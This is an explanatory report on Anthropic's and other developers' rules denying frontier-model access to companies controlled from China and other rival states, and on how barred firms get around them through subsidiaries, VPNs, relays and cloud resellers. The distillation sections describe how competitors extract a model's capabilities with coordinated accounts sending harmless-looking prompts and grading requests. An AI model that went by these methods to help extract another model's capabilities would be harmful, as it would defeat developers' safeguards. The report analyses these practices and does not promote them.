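# Denying frontier AI model access to companies controlled by rival states

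## What does it mean to deny a company access to a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Most frontier models belong to a handful of American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep them on servers and sell access to them. Under a region restriction, a developer refuses users based on where they are. OpenAI, for example, does not serve users in mainland China. Under an ownership rule, a developer refuses customers based on who owns or controls them, wherever they operate. Anthropic adopted such a rule in September 2025 that covers companies controlled from China. In both cases, the developer can deny access by ending the service, because the customer never held a copy of the model.

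### How customers reach a closed model

A model consists of parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers private, so customers use the model by sending it text and getting text back.

Businesses mostly access frontier models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's server. The customer opens an account, gives payment details and receives a key, a secret string of characters that its software attaches to every request. The server checks the key, runs the model, returns the answer and adds the cost to the bill. A subscription gives a person access to the same model through a chat window or a coding tool. In both cases the developer can see the account, payment method, internet address and requests. The developer has to infer the customer's real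 location and owner from these, or ask.

Cloud companies also sell access to models. In January 2023, Microsoft opened OpenAI's technology to customers of its cloud platform, Azure (Carpenter, 2023, *Microsoft leveraged its cloud business to access OpenAI's tech*). These customers have accounts with the cloud company, which may apply different conditions from the developer's.

Aggregators bundle several developers' models behind one account. Cursor, a coding tool, offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and its help page refers users to each developer's list of supported regions. Other intermediaries exist to get round those lists. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes routing services that forward Chinese users' requests so that they can't be traced to the users' own internet addresses. These services generally cost less than opening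 an OpenAI account and buying a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. To keep a company out, a developer therefore has to close its own API to that company and get every other seller to cooperate, or catch the ones that won't.

### Open weights and the open-weight lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them. Open-weight models need not meet the formal definition of open source, which requires a description of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included one. But a company can use a model with only the parameters and suitable computers. It needs no account or key, and the developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. The developer also cannot keep its safety measures in place, since users can remove a downloaded model's guardrails,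 as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted. When OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in 2024, many of them were untroubled and relied on open models, which at the time mostly meant Meta's, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025).

The practical value of refusing someone a closed model depends on how good the free alternative is. The usual measure is the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it from a composite benchmark score that stays on one scale over the years. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open-weight model's parameters became public.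 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. Earlier releases had lags of 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3). Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, was 175 days behind.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so two careful measurements a month apart can differ for that reason alone. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models, and the lag had reached 93 days.

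Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer, and they vary by skill. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average at about three months in October 2025. For models released between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months, similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, estimated about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months in August 2026, Semafor reported.

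All these figures may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on seventeen benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public but eight to ten months where they were private. One likely explanation is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Laboratories may also have reached a given score well before they released anything, as Raschka pointed out, so a lag measured from public release understates the distance between the laboratories themselves.

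A few months can matter a good deal. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Once an open-weight model can do this, defenders cannot ask its developer to suspend the attacker's account.

### How distillation works

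Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a laboratory that wants its own model to be better at repairing software could write 50,000 descriptions of broken programs and send each one to a frontier model through the API. The frontier model returns 50,000 repairs with explanations. The laboratory then runs the repaired programs, throws away the answers that fail, and trains its own model on the rest.

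That last step is ordinary training with borrowed examples. Call the prompt $x$ and the stronger model's answer $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, where each $y_i$ is a token (a word or a piece of one). The laboratory adjusts its own model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The weaker model learns to give a high probability to each token that the stronger model generated, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. It picks up the stronger model's way of solving the problem without the laboratory having to discover it, even though the stronger model's parameters never leave the server.

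A model's answers can also provide grades and examples of reasoning for training another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models, described prompts that had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A laboratory can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and getting a score. Other prompts had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. A single prompt of this sort looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a request to act as an expert data analyst, and tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, revealed the practice.

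Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but they object when competitors distill them. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build rival models with its outputs, and an early dispute over this involved ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In December 2023 The Verge, a technology news site, reported from internal documents that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of developing its own language model. ByteDance acknowledged that it had used GPT-generated data to annotate the model and said that it had removed the data around the middle of that year, according to TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023). OpenAI suspended the account but called ByteDance's use of its API "minimal". That description may not reflect ByteDance's total use of OpenAI's models,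 because most of the traffic went through Microsoft's Azure.

### The reasons for refusing

Anthropic gave three reasons for restricting access in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The company does not hide that it competes with the laboratories it shuts out. One of the harms it lists is that they could use its models to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries.

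The first argument for denying access is legal compulsion. A company under Chinese control may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services if the state demands it, whatever its staff would prefer and wherever its offices are. If that is right, a contract with such a customer offers little protection, because the customer may not be free to keep its word. The announcement cites no case in which a government made a customer hand anything over. OpenAI, by contrast, allows some Chinese-owned firms to use its models from countries where it believes it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reported in 2026. The disagreement is over whether a seller can detect misuse in time, since a customer's ownership matters much less if it can.

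Anthropic's next concern is military and intelligence use. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) summarised Wall Street Journal reporting that a wide range of Chinese companies were helping the country's army adopt advanced technology, for uses from designing underwater drones to making decisions in combat. A frontier model sold to one of those companies could be used in that work. But an army can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where no American company will see what it does. Denying access therefore withholds only closed models' lead over open ones, which is a few months in general and rather more in cybersecurity.

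The remaining reason is distillation. Anthropic argues that a competitor can use it to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, and that the resulting model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the competitor then publishes the parameters, the capabilities spread beyond any government's control.

Refusing access could lengthen the open-weight lag, which is the time from a closed model's release until a rival laboratory has collected its outputs, trained on them, and published the result for anyone to download. If refusal keeps the outputs from the rival, the rival has to find the same methods through its own research, and its open-weight version should arrive later or be weaker. The argument applies to the laboratories concerned because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. On Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight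 model trailed the best Chinese one by about three months in December 2026. Moonshot, which made the Chinese model, is among the laboratories that Anthropic accused.

The argument can fail in several ways. The rival may get the outputs anyway, through a reseller or a subsidiary. It may not need them much if its progress comes mainly from its own researchers and chips. Or another company that was never denied access, such as Amazon, may publish an equally good model. Anthropic says in a post that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities they took from American models, but it doesn't give a figure.

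### Region restrictions up to mid-2025

OpenAI left mainland China and Hong Kong off its list of supported places when it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. In February 2023, Chinese regulators told Tencent, Ant Group and other technology companies not to offer ChatGPT to the public. Neither measure cut off access to the API. Lu found that for more than a year, developers in China could often call it without a VPN, though the calls sometimes failed.

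In June 2024 OpenAI emailed organisations whose requests came from unsupported places to say it would take further steps to block them from July 9. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) described this as enforcement of an existing policy and could not establish the motive. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* observed that no government had ordered the block. Lu guessed that OpenAI might be worried about hacking or about rivals training on the outputs, or might expect Washington to soon regulate access to models as it already regulated chips.

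GZERO Media treated the block as the end of China's back-door access. The developers Lu spoke to were less impressed, because many of them already used VPNs or routing services. Customers in China could also reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure. On the day the news spread in China, Microsoft's official WeChat account published a guide to moving from OpenAI's own API to Microsoft's version. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong* reports that the company said nothing had changed for eligible customers there. Microsoft ended the service for individual developers in mainland China that October, citing regulatory requirements, but business customers kept it, according to Liu's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*.

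Some customers left, and Chinese developers tried to attract them. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) offered 150 million free tokens to anyone who switched, and Baidu made its flagship model free for the first time. The speech-technology company iFlytek later said calls to its API had surged. When a refusal covers ordinary businesses as well as rival laboratories, some of those businesses become paying customers of the laboratories.

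These restrictions did not cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI's email told recipients that "you will need to access the service in a supported region" (Slashdot, *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9*). A Chinese group could comply by setting up a company abroad, opening the account there and sending its requests from a server in the same country. ByteDance was already doing something similar in 2023. It licensed GPT from Microsoft and said it used the model in products for markets outside China (He, *TikTok parent ByteDance says it's using OpenAI technology*). Anthropic's rules had the same gap. They barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from buying its services (Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025), but by September 2025 Anthropic was complaining that companies from such places still used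 the services through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

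## What does Anthropic's ownership rule forbid?

Anthropic closed the subsidiary gap, at least on paper, with an update dated September 4, 2025, that bars customers anywhere in the world if someone in an unsupported region controls them. The Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quoted an outside observer who called this the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

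### The control test and the majority test

Under the update, organisations can't use Claude if their "ownership structures subject them to control from jurisdictions" where Anthropic does not offer its products. Anthropic writes that this "includes" entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions", so majority ownership is only one way to fall under the rule. For example, if a Beijing company holds 40% of a Dublin firm and a shareholder agreement lets it appoint most of the board, it controls the firm, and the firm can't use Claude.

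The majority test depends on where the owning company has its headquarters. It covers the subsidiaries of a Shanghai company even if American pension funds hold most of that company's shares. As worded, the test applies only when the owner is a company, so it doesn't cover a Dublin firm that a Chinese citizen personally owns in full. The control test could still cover that firm, particularly if the owner lives in China.

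Anthropic did not define "control" in the announcement. It could mean a majority of votes, the power to appoint directors, a veto over the budget, or a contract the business can't run without. A firm can work out its ownership percentages from its share register, but may have to guess whether Anthropic would consider it controlled from China.

### The rule in the current contract

Businesses that buy Claude directly from Anthropic agree to its *Commercial Terms of Service*. In November 2026 those terms bound customers to a separate Supported Regions Policy and gave no ownership percentage themselves. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) summarises the policy as barring people located in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly.

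This is broader than the 2025 announcement in two ways. The policy now counts individual owners, so it may apply to the Chinese citizen with the Dublin firm. It also bars employees of companies registered in an unsupported region, even if they work elsewhere, so an engineer in Berlin employed by a Moscow company can't use Claude. However, "controlling stake" is Meduza's paraphrase, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic still uses a 50% threshold.

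Meduza compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's supported-regions page and found them identical, although some outlets reported these restrictions as new in November 2026. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) ("Anthropic has tightened the rules on access to Claude for companies from Russia") reported that organisations under Russian control would lose access to Claude through the website, the API and cloud platforms from November 12. A new version of a separate document, the Usage Policy, took effect that day. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

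Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) limits what people may do with Claude, and it applies equally to customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers. The Supported Regions Policy limits who may be a customer. The difference matters most for distillation. The commercial terms already forbid all customers from training competing models through the service or reselling access without approval. But Anthropic has to notice the conduct to enforce these bans, which is hard when each request looks harmless. It only has to find out who owns the customer to enforce the ownership rule.

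The contract lets Anthropic suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the policy, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Anthropic can also end any business contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, so it could drop Chinese-owned customers one by one even without an ownership rule. The rule adds a published standard that law-abiding companies will apply to themselves, and it gives Anthropic grounds to cut off the others immediately.

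### Working out who owns what

The announcement doesn't explain how to measure indirect ownership. If a Chinese parent owns 60% of a Singapore holding company that owns 80% of an Irish firm, the two usual methods give opposite answers about whether the rule covers the Irish firm.

One method multiplies the stakes along the chain:

$$0.60 \times 0.80 = 0.48$$

On this count the parent owns 48% of the Irish firm, just under the threshold. The other method tests each link in the chain separately. The parent owns most of the Singapore company, so the Singapore company counts as Chinese-owned. That company owns most of the Irish firm, so the Irish firm counts as Chinese-owned too.

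Multiplication gives the parent's share of the profits. If the Irish firm pays out €100 and the holding passes on everything it receives, €48 reaches the parent in China. The link-by-link method shows who has control. With 60% of the votes, the parent can normally choose the holding's directors, who can then use the holding's 80% to choose the Irish firm's directors.

Anthropic is concerned that the Chinese state could make a parent give orders to its subsidiary, and the parent can do that with 48% of the profits as easily as with 100%. The link-by-link method therefore fits the purpose of the rule better. Multiplication would also be easy to exploit, because a parent with 51% at each of three levels controls the company at the bottom but has a multiplied stake of only about 13% ($0.51^3 \approx 0.13$). The control test should cover the Irish firm whichever method Anthropic uses for the majority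 test.

Multiplying the stakes is sometimes stricter than counting link by link. Suppose the parent owns 40% of the Irish firm directly and 45% of a holding company that owns another 40% of the firm. Multiplication gives the parent $0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.40 = 0.58$, a majority. Under link-by-link counting, the holding company's shares don't count because the parent doesn't own a majority of it, so the parent has only its direct 40%.

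A 50/50 joint venture between a Chinese company and a German one falls outside the majority test, because the Chinese company doesn't own more than half. Whether it meets the control test depends on the agreement between the partners. If the Chinese partner has a casting vote, it has control in any ordinary sense. If neither partner can act alone, the Chinese one can block decisions but can't impose them, and it's unclear whether Anthropic would call that control.

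If two Chinese companies each own 30% of a firm, they own 60% between them. Anthropic's use of the plural "companies" suggests adding their stakes together, but it did not say so outright. One could object that neither company has a majority and that they may be rivals who never vote together. However, a government that can legally compel both owners can make them vote together, which supports adding the stakes.

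The hardest case is a company that Chinese founders started in Hangzhou and then moved to Singapore. If the founders hold most of the shares personally, no company headquartered in China owns it, and the majority test does not apply. In Meduza's summary of the policy, the founders might count as people "from" an unsupported region, but "from" could refer to where they live or to their nationality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) described the test as whether someone controls the company from an unsupported area, which suggests that founders who have moved to Singapore would pass. But if the company still has engineers in China, or the founders still have family there, Chinese officials would have leverage over the company that does not appear in its share register.

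| Case | Majority test | Control test | US government method, if the Chinese owners were on a US list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish firm, 60% then 80% | Yes link by link, no by multiplication | Yes | Yes |
| 50/50 joint venture | No | Depends on the partners' agreement | Yes |
| Two Chinese owners, 30% each | Yes if Anthropic adds the stakes | Probably | Yes |
| Founders hold the shares, headquarters now in Singapore | No | Depends on where the founders are and what ties remain | Yes if listed founders own at least 50% |

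### How the US Treasury and Commerce Department count

The US government has its own rules for companies that use subsidiaries to avoid restrictions, and they answer most of the questions Anthropic left open. The Treasury's 50 percent rule, the older one, extends sanctions on a person or company to the businesses they own. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, modelled its Affiliates Rule on the Treasury's and issued it on September 30, 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic's update. According to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), the Affiliates Rule extends export restrictions to any entity in which listed parties own 50% or more, individually or together. The main list is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply, and another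 list names military end users.

Kharon, a company that sells data for this kind of compliance check, worked through some examples. If two listed companies each own 25% of a business, the total is 50% and the rule applies. In a chain of ownership, the test applies to each company in turn. Suppose listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C, and C owns half of company D. C reaches the 50% threshold, so it counts as restricted, and its half of D makes D restricted as well. D is restricted even though multiplying the stakes along the chain would give the listed companies only 25% of it.

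Both government rules are based on ownership, not control. If a listed company runs a business through a 40% stake and a friendly board, the Affiliates Rule does not cover that business, but Anthropic's control test would. The Commerce Department treats a large minority stake as a warning sign that calls for further checks. It also requires an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer to find out how much, or to get a licence before going ahead if it can't.

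The larger difference is that the government rules count only owners named on a list, while Anthropic's rule counts every owner headquartered in a restricted country. The government rules would restrict the Irish firm only if its Chinese parent were listed. Anthropic's rule therefore covers far more businesses, most of which no US agency has accused of anything.

Commerce took a similar country-based approach to advanced chips in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), one of the new licence requirements depends on whether a data centre's customer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China or another listed country. This test doesn't require adding up ownership percentages, but it wouldn't cover the company that moved from Hangzhou to Singapore if that company has no parent in China.

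The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The White House suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade arrangement with China, although the suspension applies to every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delayed its return from November 2026 to January 10, 2027. Kharon reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September and cited efforts to reach a broader deal with Beijing. While the rule is suspended, an exporter may sell to a listed company's subsidiary on the same terms as to any other unlisted customer, unless the subsidiary is acting as a front for its parent.

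Anthropic has kept its ownership rule in place for over a year, while the government has traded its own away, at least for now. Anthropic could also change its rule by posting new commercial terms 30 days in advance.

### Who loses access, and what it costs Anthropic

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that the rule could affect. All three are based in China, where Anthropic already refused to sell, so they stood to lose access through their foreign businesses. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) confirmed that the rule covers those businesses. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relayed reports that ByteDance and Ant Group had nonetheless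 used overseas entities and cloud services to get round the restrictions.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", a figure Tom's Hardware repeated in *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion at the time, so it could afford the loss. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from the company, which looks more principled if the rule is costly. It was also a forecast, and the actual loss could be smaller if barred customers buy Claude through resellers, since some of that money still reaches Anthropic.

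The rule has commercial benefits too. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that the US government might restrict its dealings with China-linked customers, which would shrink its market. The filing, as summarised in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), also listed regulatory action and damage to the company's reputation as possible results of failing, or seeming to fail, to keep foreign state actors away from its models. A company that expects Washington to impose such limits gives up less by adopting them early. The rule also fits the politics of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has publicly called for technological sanctions on China. The security argument could still be right, but these other benefits make the lost revenue weak evidence of how strongly Anthropic believes it.

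### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft allow

Anthropic's largest competitors have set different limits. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Google and OpenAI supply AI to Chinese groups. When Microsoft cut off individual developers in mainland China, it kept its Azure OpenAI business customers there.

OpenAI has since tightened its control of intermediaries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that, from November 20, 2026, services need OpenAI's approval to give their users direct access to its models. This could help keep out resellers that hide their customers' identity. It would not stop a Chinese-owned company from opening an account in Singapore under its own name, because OpenAI may be willing to serve that company.

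These differences limit what Anthropic can achieve alone. If the Irish firm loses Claude, it can immediately try OpenAI or Google, and may lose little for ordinary office work. A laboratory that wants outputs to train on can collect them from another frontier model, if that developer doesn't catch it. Anthropic's refusal then withholds only Claude's advantage over its closest American competitors, which is smaller than its advantage over open-weight models. A single developer's case for an ownership rule therefore depends partly on the hope that others will adopt one.

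### Is it fair to bar a company for its shareholders?

The rule bars a Chinese-owned hotel in Dublin from using Claude to answer booking enquiries, even if its managers are Irish, it keeps its data in Ireland, and it has never dealt with a Chinese official. The hotel has done nothing wrong and can't regain access by changing its behaviour, because the ban is based on its ownership. The 2025 announcement offered no exemption for low-risk businesses. The rule also affects workers, such as an engineer in Berlin who loses a tool because of where their employer is registered.

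Individual users have complained of arbitrary treatment too. In November 2026 EconoTimes collected reports from paying customers who had used Chinese passports for Anthropic's identity checks. One passed the check and later lost access. Another passed on October 31, faced a second review on November 12 and then lost the account, while others kept their access. These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic has not published totals for checks or closures. EconoTimes' description of the rules does not list nationality as a ground for refusal, and signs of access from an unsupported region or of unauthorised resale can prompt a check, so some accounts may have been closed for reasons other than nationality.

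Based on its argument about legal compulsion, Anthropic would reply that the hotel's honesty is irrelevant. The Irish managers may sincerely promise never to misuse Claude, but the parent company can replace them and has to answer to Beijing. If that is right, Anthropic can learn little about what a customer might have to do next year by checking its character or past conduct.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the rule treats honest people as suspects, but a weaker answer to the complaint that the rule is too broad. A government that could give a company an order may be unlikely to do so, or may gain little from it. The Chinese state would gain very little from a hotel's booking assistant, but a great deal from an AI laboratory's subsidiary or a supplier of military drones. A narrower rule could bar the subsidiary and the drone supplier but admit the hotel. Anthropic would then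 have to find out what each customer does as well as who owns it, and notice if the hotel's account began sending requests on behalf of a sister company that trains models.

The compulsion argument also applies to companies that the rule doesn't cover. A German carmaker with factories, staff and most of its growth in China has a lot to lose if it refuses a request from the authorities there, but neither test bars it because its owners are German. Ownership is a proxy for a government's leverage over a company. It is easier to look up than the alternatives, but it bars some companies that Beijing would never bother to pressure and allows others that it could.

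## How do barred companies get in through subsidiaries and cloud services?

A company that Anthropic bars can still use Claude through an account held by someone Anthropic accepts, such as a foreign subsidiary, an employee with a personal subscription, or a front company with no visible tie to China. It can also buy access to Claude from a cloud provider, which may screen customers differently. The best evidence that large Chinese groups have used such routes comes from a Financial Times investigation published on July 2, 2026.

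### What the Financial Times found

The Financial Times reported that Ant Group, the company behind the Alipay payment service, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. It also reported that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, which they accessed through VPNs, and that some other companies used foreign subsidiaries to get Claude on Microsoft's Azure. A summary of the report, *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), attributed the findings to people familiar with the matter and said the practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no US or Chinese law.

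The claim about ByteDance has the clearer basis. Now Finance's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026) ("Anthropic reportedly steps up efforts to stop Chinese firms using Claude by detours") attributes it to five ByteDance employees, who said that the company does not itself help anyone get Claude but began this year to let engineers claim back the cost of personal subscriptions. If so, ByteDance paid for access that its engineers had obtained on their own, against Anthropic's rules.

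Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* and The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) include a response from Anthropic but none from Ant or ByteDance. These articles repeat findings from the same investigation, so they don't corroborate it.

The findings are about using Claude, not distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation. Neither Ant nor ByteDance is on that list. Ordinary use can still help a competitor. In *Anthropic plugs the gaps in access to Claude to stop Beijing*, Carlini argued that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, speeds up the development of new AI models. ByteDance builds its own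 language models, so its engineers could benefit this way without distilling Claude.

### How Anthropic responded

In its statement, Anthropic repeated that it forbids access from China and called itself "the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to PRC-controlled companies" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). It said it works with partners to find and ban accounts that break the rules. The statement, as The News International quoted it, did not mention Ant or ByteDance or give the number of accounts closed.

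The company was already verifying users and blocking payments from Chinese banks. The Financial Times reported that the company had since stepped up its checks, for example by looking at the time zone on a user's computer, and had targeted relays, the resellers' servers that forward requests from China.

Some of this work began before the investigation appeared. On June 30 a Reddit user wrote that Claude Code had contained undisclosed detection code since a version released on April 2. The code reportedly looked for signs of a Chinese location or employer, including Ant and ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware. If that is right, Anthropic suspected that people at both companies were using its tool about three months before the newspaper reported it. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the code was an experiment from March to stop account abuse and distillation, and that stronger safeguards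 had replaced it.

OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, noted that the hidden check also raised serious privacy concerns for developers who use the tool. After the reports, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code. As a Chinese company, Alibaba was already barred from Claude, so the ban would have had little point unless some of its staff were using the tool anyway.

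### A subsidiary with a real business

When Anthropic adopted the ownership rule in September 2025, The Decoder cited a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were helping their parent companies get around controls and acquire US technology. Ten months later, the Financial Times described companies using the same method to get access to Claude.

These subsidiaries can be real businesses. Ant's overseas arm, Ant International, is based in Singapore and runs payment services including Alipay+ and WorldFirst. Caixin Global (2025) put its value at roughly 200 billion yuan, or $28 billion. The reports do not say whether Ant International was the entity linked to the Claude accounts, but a business like it would have its own reasons to buy a coding tool.

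If such a subsidiary buys directly from Anthropic, its billing address, company registration and internet addresses may be genuinely Singaporean, but none identifies the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the firm. A company register may name only the immediate shareholder, which could be a holding company in a third country.

The subsidiary's name may be enough to identify a parent as well known as Ant. If the accounts carried that name, a web search would have revealed the parent, and either nobody looked or nobody acted. If they were in the name of an obscure affiliate, Anthropic would have had to trace the shareholders. The reports don't say which it was, and the two failures call for different remedies.

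A corporate account also lets the subsidiary give logins to the rest of the group. Anthropic can't tell from the registration whether a user works in Singapore or Hangzhou. Usage may be a better clue. If a firm with 200 employees has 2,000 active users, most of them must work somewhere else. But a subsidiary with thousands of employees could add a few hundred colleagues in China without standing out.

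Corporate restructuring can make a company's owner harder to identify even when the company hides nothing. Caixin Global reported, for example, that Ant International was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. Suppose a Chinese parent sells 55% of a Singapore subsidiary to thousands of investors and keeps 45%. The subsidiary no longer falls under the majority test, although the parent can probably still outvote the scattered shareholders and choose the board. Anthropic could still apply its control test, but it would have to study how shareholders vote, not just how many shares they own.

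### An employee with a personal subscription

When a ByteDance engineer buys a personal subscription, Anthropic deals with an individual. Anthropic can't see the expense claim the engineer later files with ByteDance, and a VPN hides the engineer's location.

The ownership rule is hard to apply when the customer is an individual engineer, who has no shareholders. An identity check would not show the engineer's employer. If Anthropic can establish that the engineer is in China, it can rely on the simpler region restriction. An engineer working for ByteDance in Singapore is a harder case, because Anthropic would need to know who employs the engineer and who owns that employer.

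This route is hard to close because there is no central account, so if Anthropic bans one engineer, the others can keep using Claude. It is less useful to the company than a corporate contract, though, because managers can't easily control what employees send to Claude, and employees may be sending the company's source code to an American competitor. ByteDance apparently accepted that risk, while Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude.

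A few hundred engineers can each use a coding assistant through personal accounts, but a company would struggle to run a product for millions of customers on their subscriptions. For that it needs an API account, which it has to get through a subsidiary, cloud company or reseller.

### Who checks a customer that buys from a cloud company?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud platforms. Anthropic's ownership rule covers those customers too, but the cloud company signs them up and bills them, so Anthropic has to rely on that company's records to apply the rule. The cloud company may have known a customer for years, and its sales staff may have visited the customer's office.

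Microsoft has no general reason to refuse Chinese-owned businesses as cloud customers. They can lawfully rent storage or run databases, and Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models to business customers in China. To enforce Anthropic's rule, Microsoft has to identify Chinese-owned customers even though they can buy almost everything else in its catalogue.

In June 2026, Microsoft sold Claude only to customers with a paid Azure subscription under one of its agreements for large businesses and a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells its models. It excluded free trials, student accounts and subscriptions bought through its reseller programme. These conditions make it hard to open many disposable accounts, but they do little to stop a subsidiary of a large Chinese group, which is the sort of customer that has such an agreement.

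Before deploying Claude with a starter kit described by Microsoft, a customer states its legal name, country and industry, and accepts Anthropic's terms, including the Supported Regions Policy. These details don't include the company's owner, so a Chinese-owned payments firm in Singapore could truthfully give its registered name, "SG" and "finance". Its only breach would be accepting a policy that bars it, which it might not have read. If customers also had to name their ultimate parent, a barred company would at least have to lie to get access, which would make a later ban easier to justify.

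After the sale, Anthropic can see much of how customers use Claude on Azure, because it operates the service there whether the model runs on Azure's machines or Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* (Foundry is Microsoft's platform for AI models), the company keeps identifiers, usage and billing data, and scores from its safety systems. It can also review the content that those systems flag. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure (InfoQ, 2026), so it is better placed to spot misuse of GPT on its platform than misuse of Claude.

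Amazon's main service, Bedrock, gives Anthropic much less information for spotting barred customers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* promises that Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs the model. This appeals to a bank that wants to keep its requests private, but it means Anthropic depends on Amazon to notice a barred customer. Amazon sets the conditions of access for each Claude model and opens several of them to all Bedrock customers.

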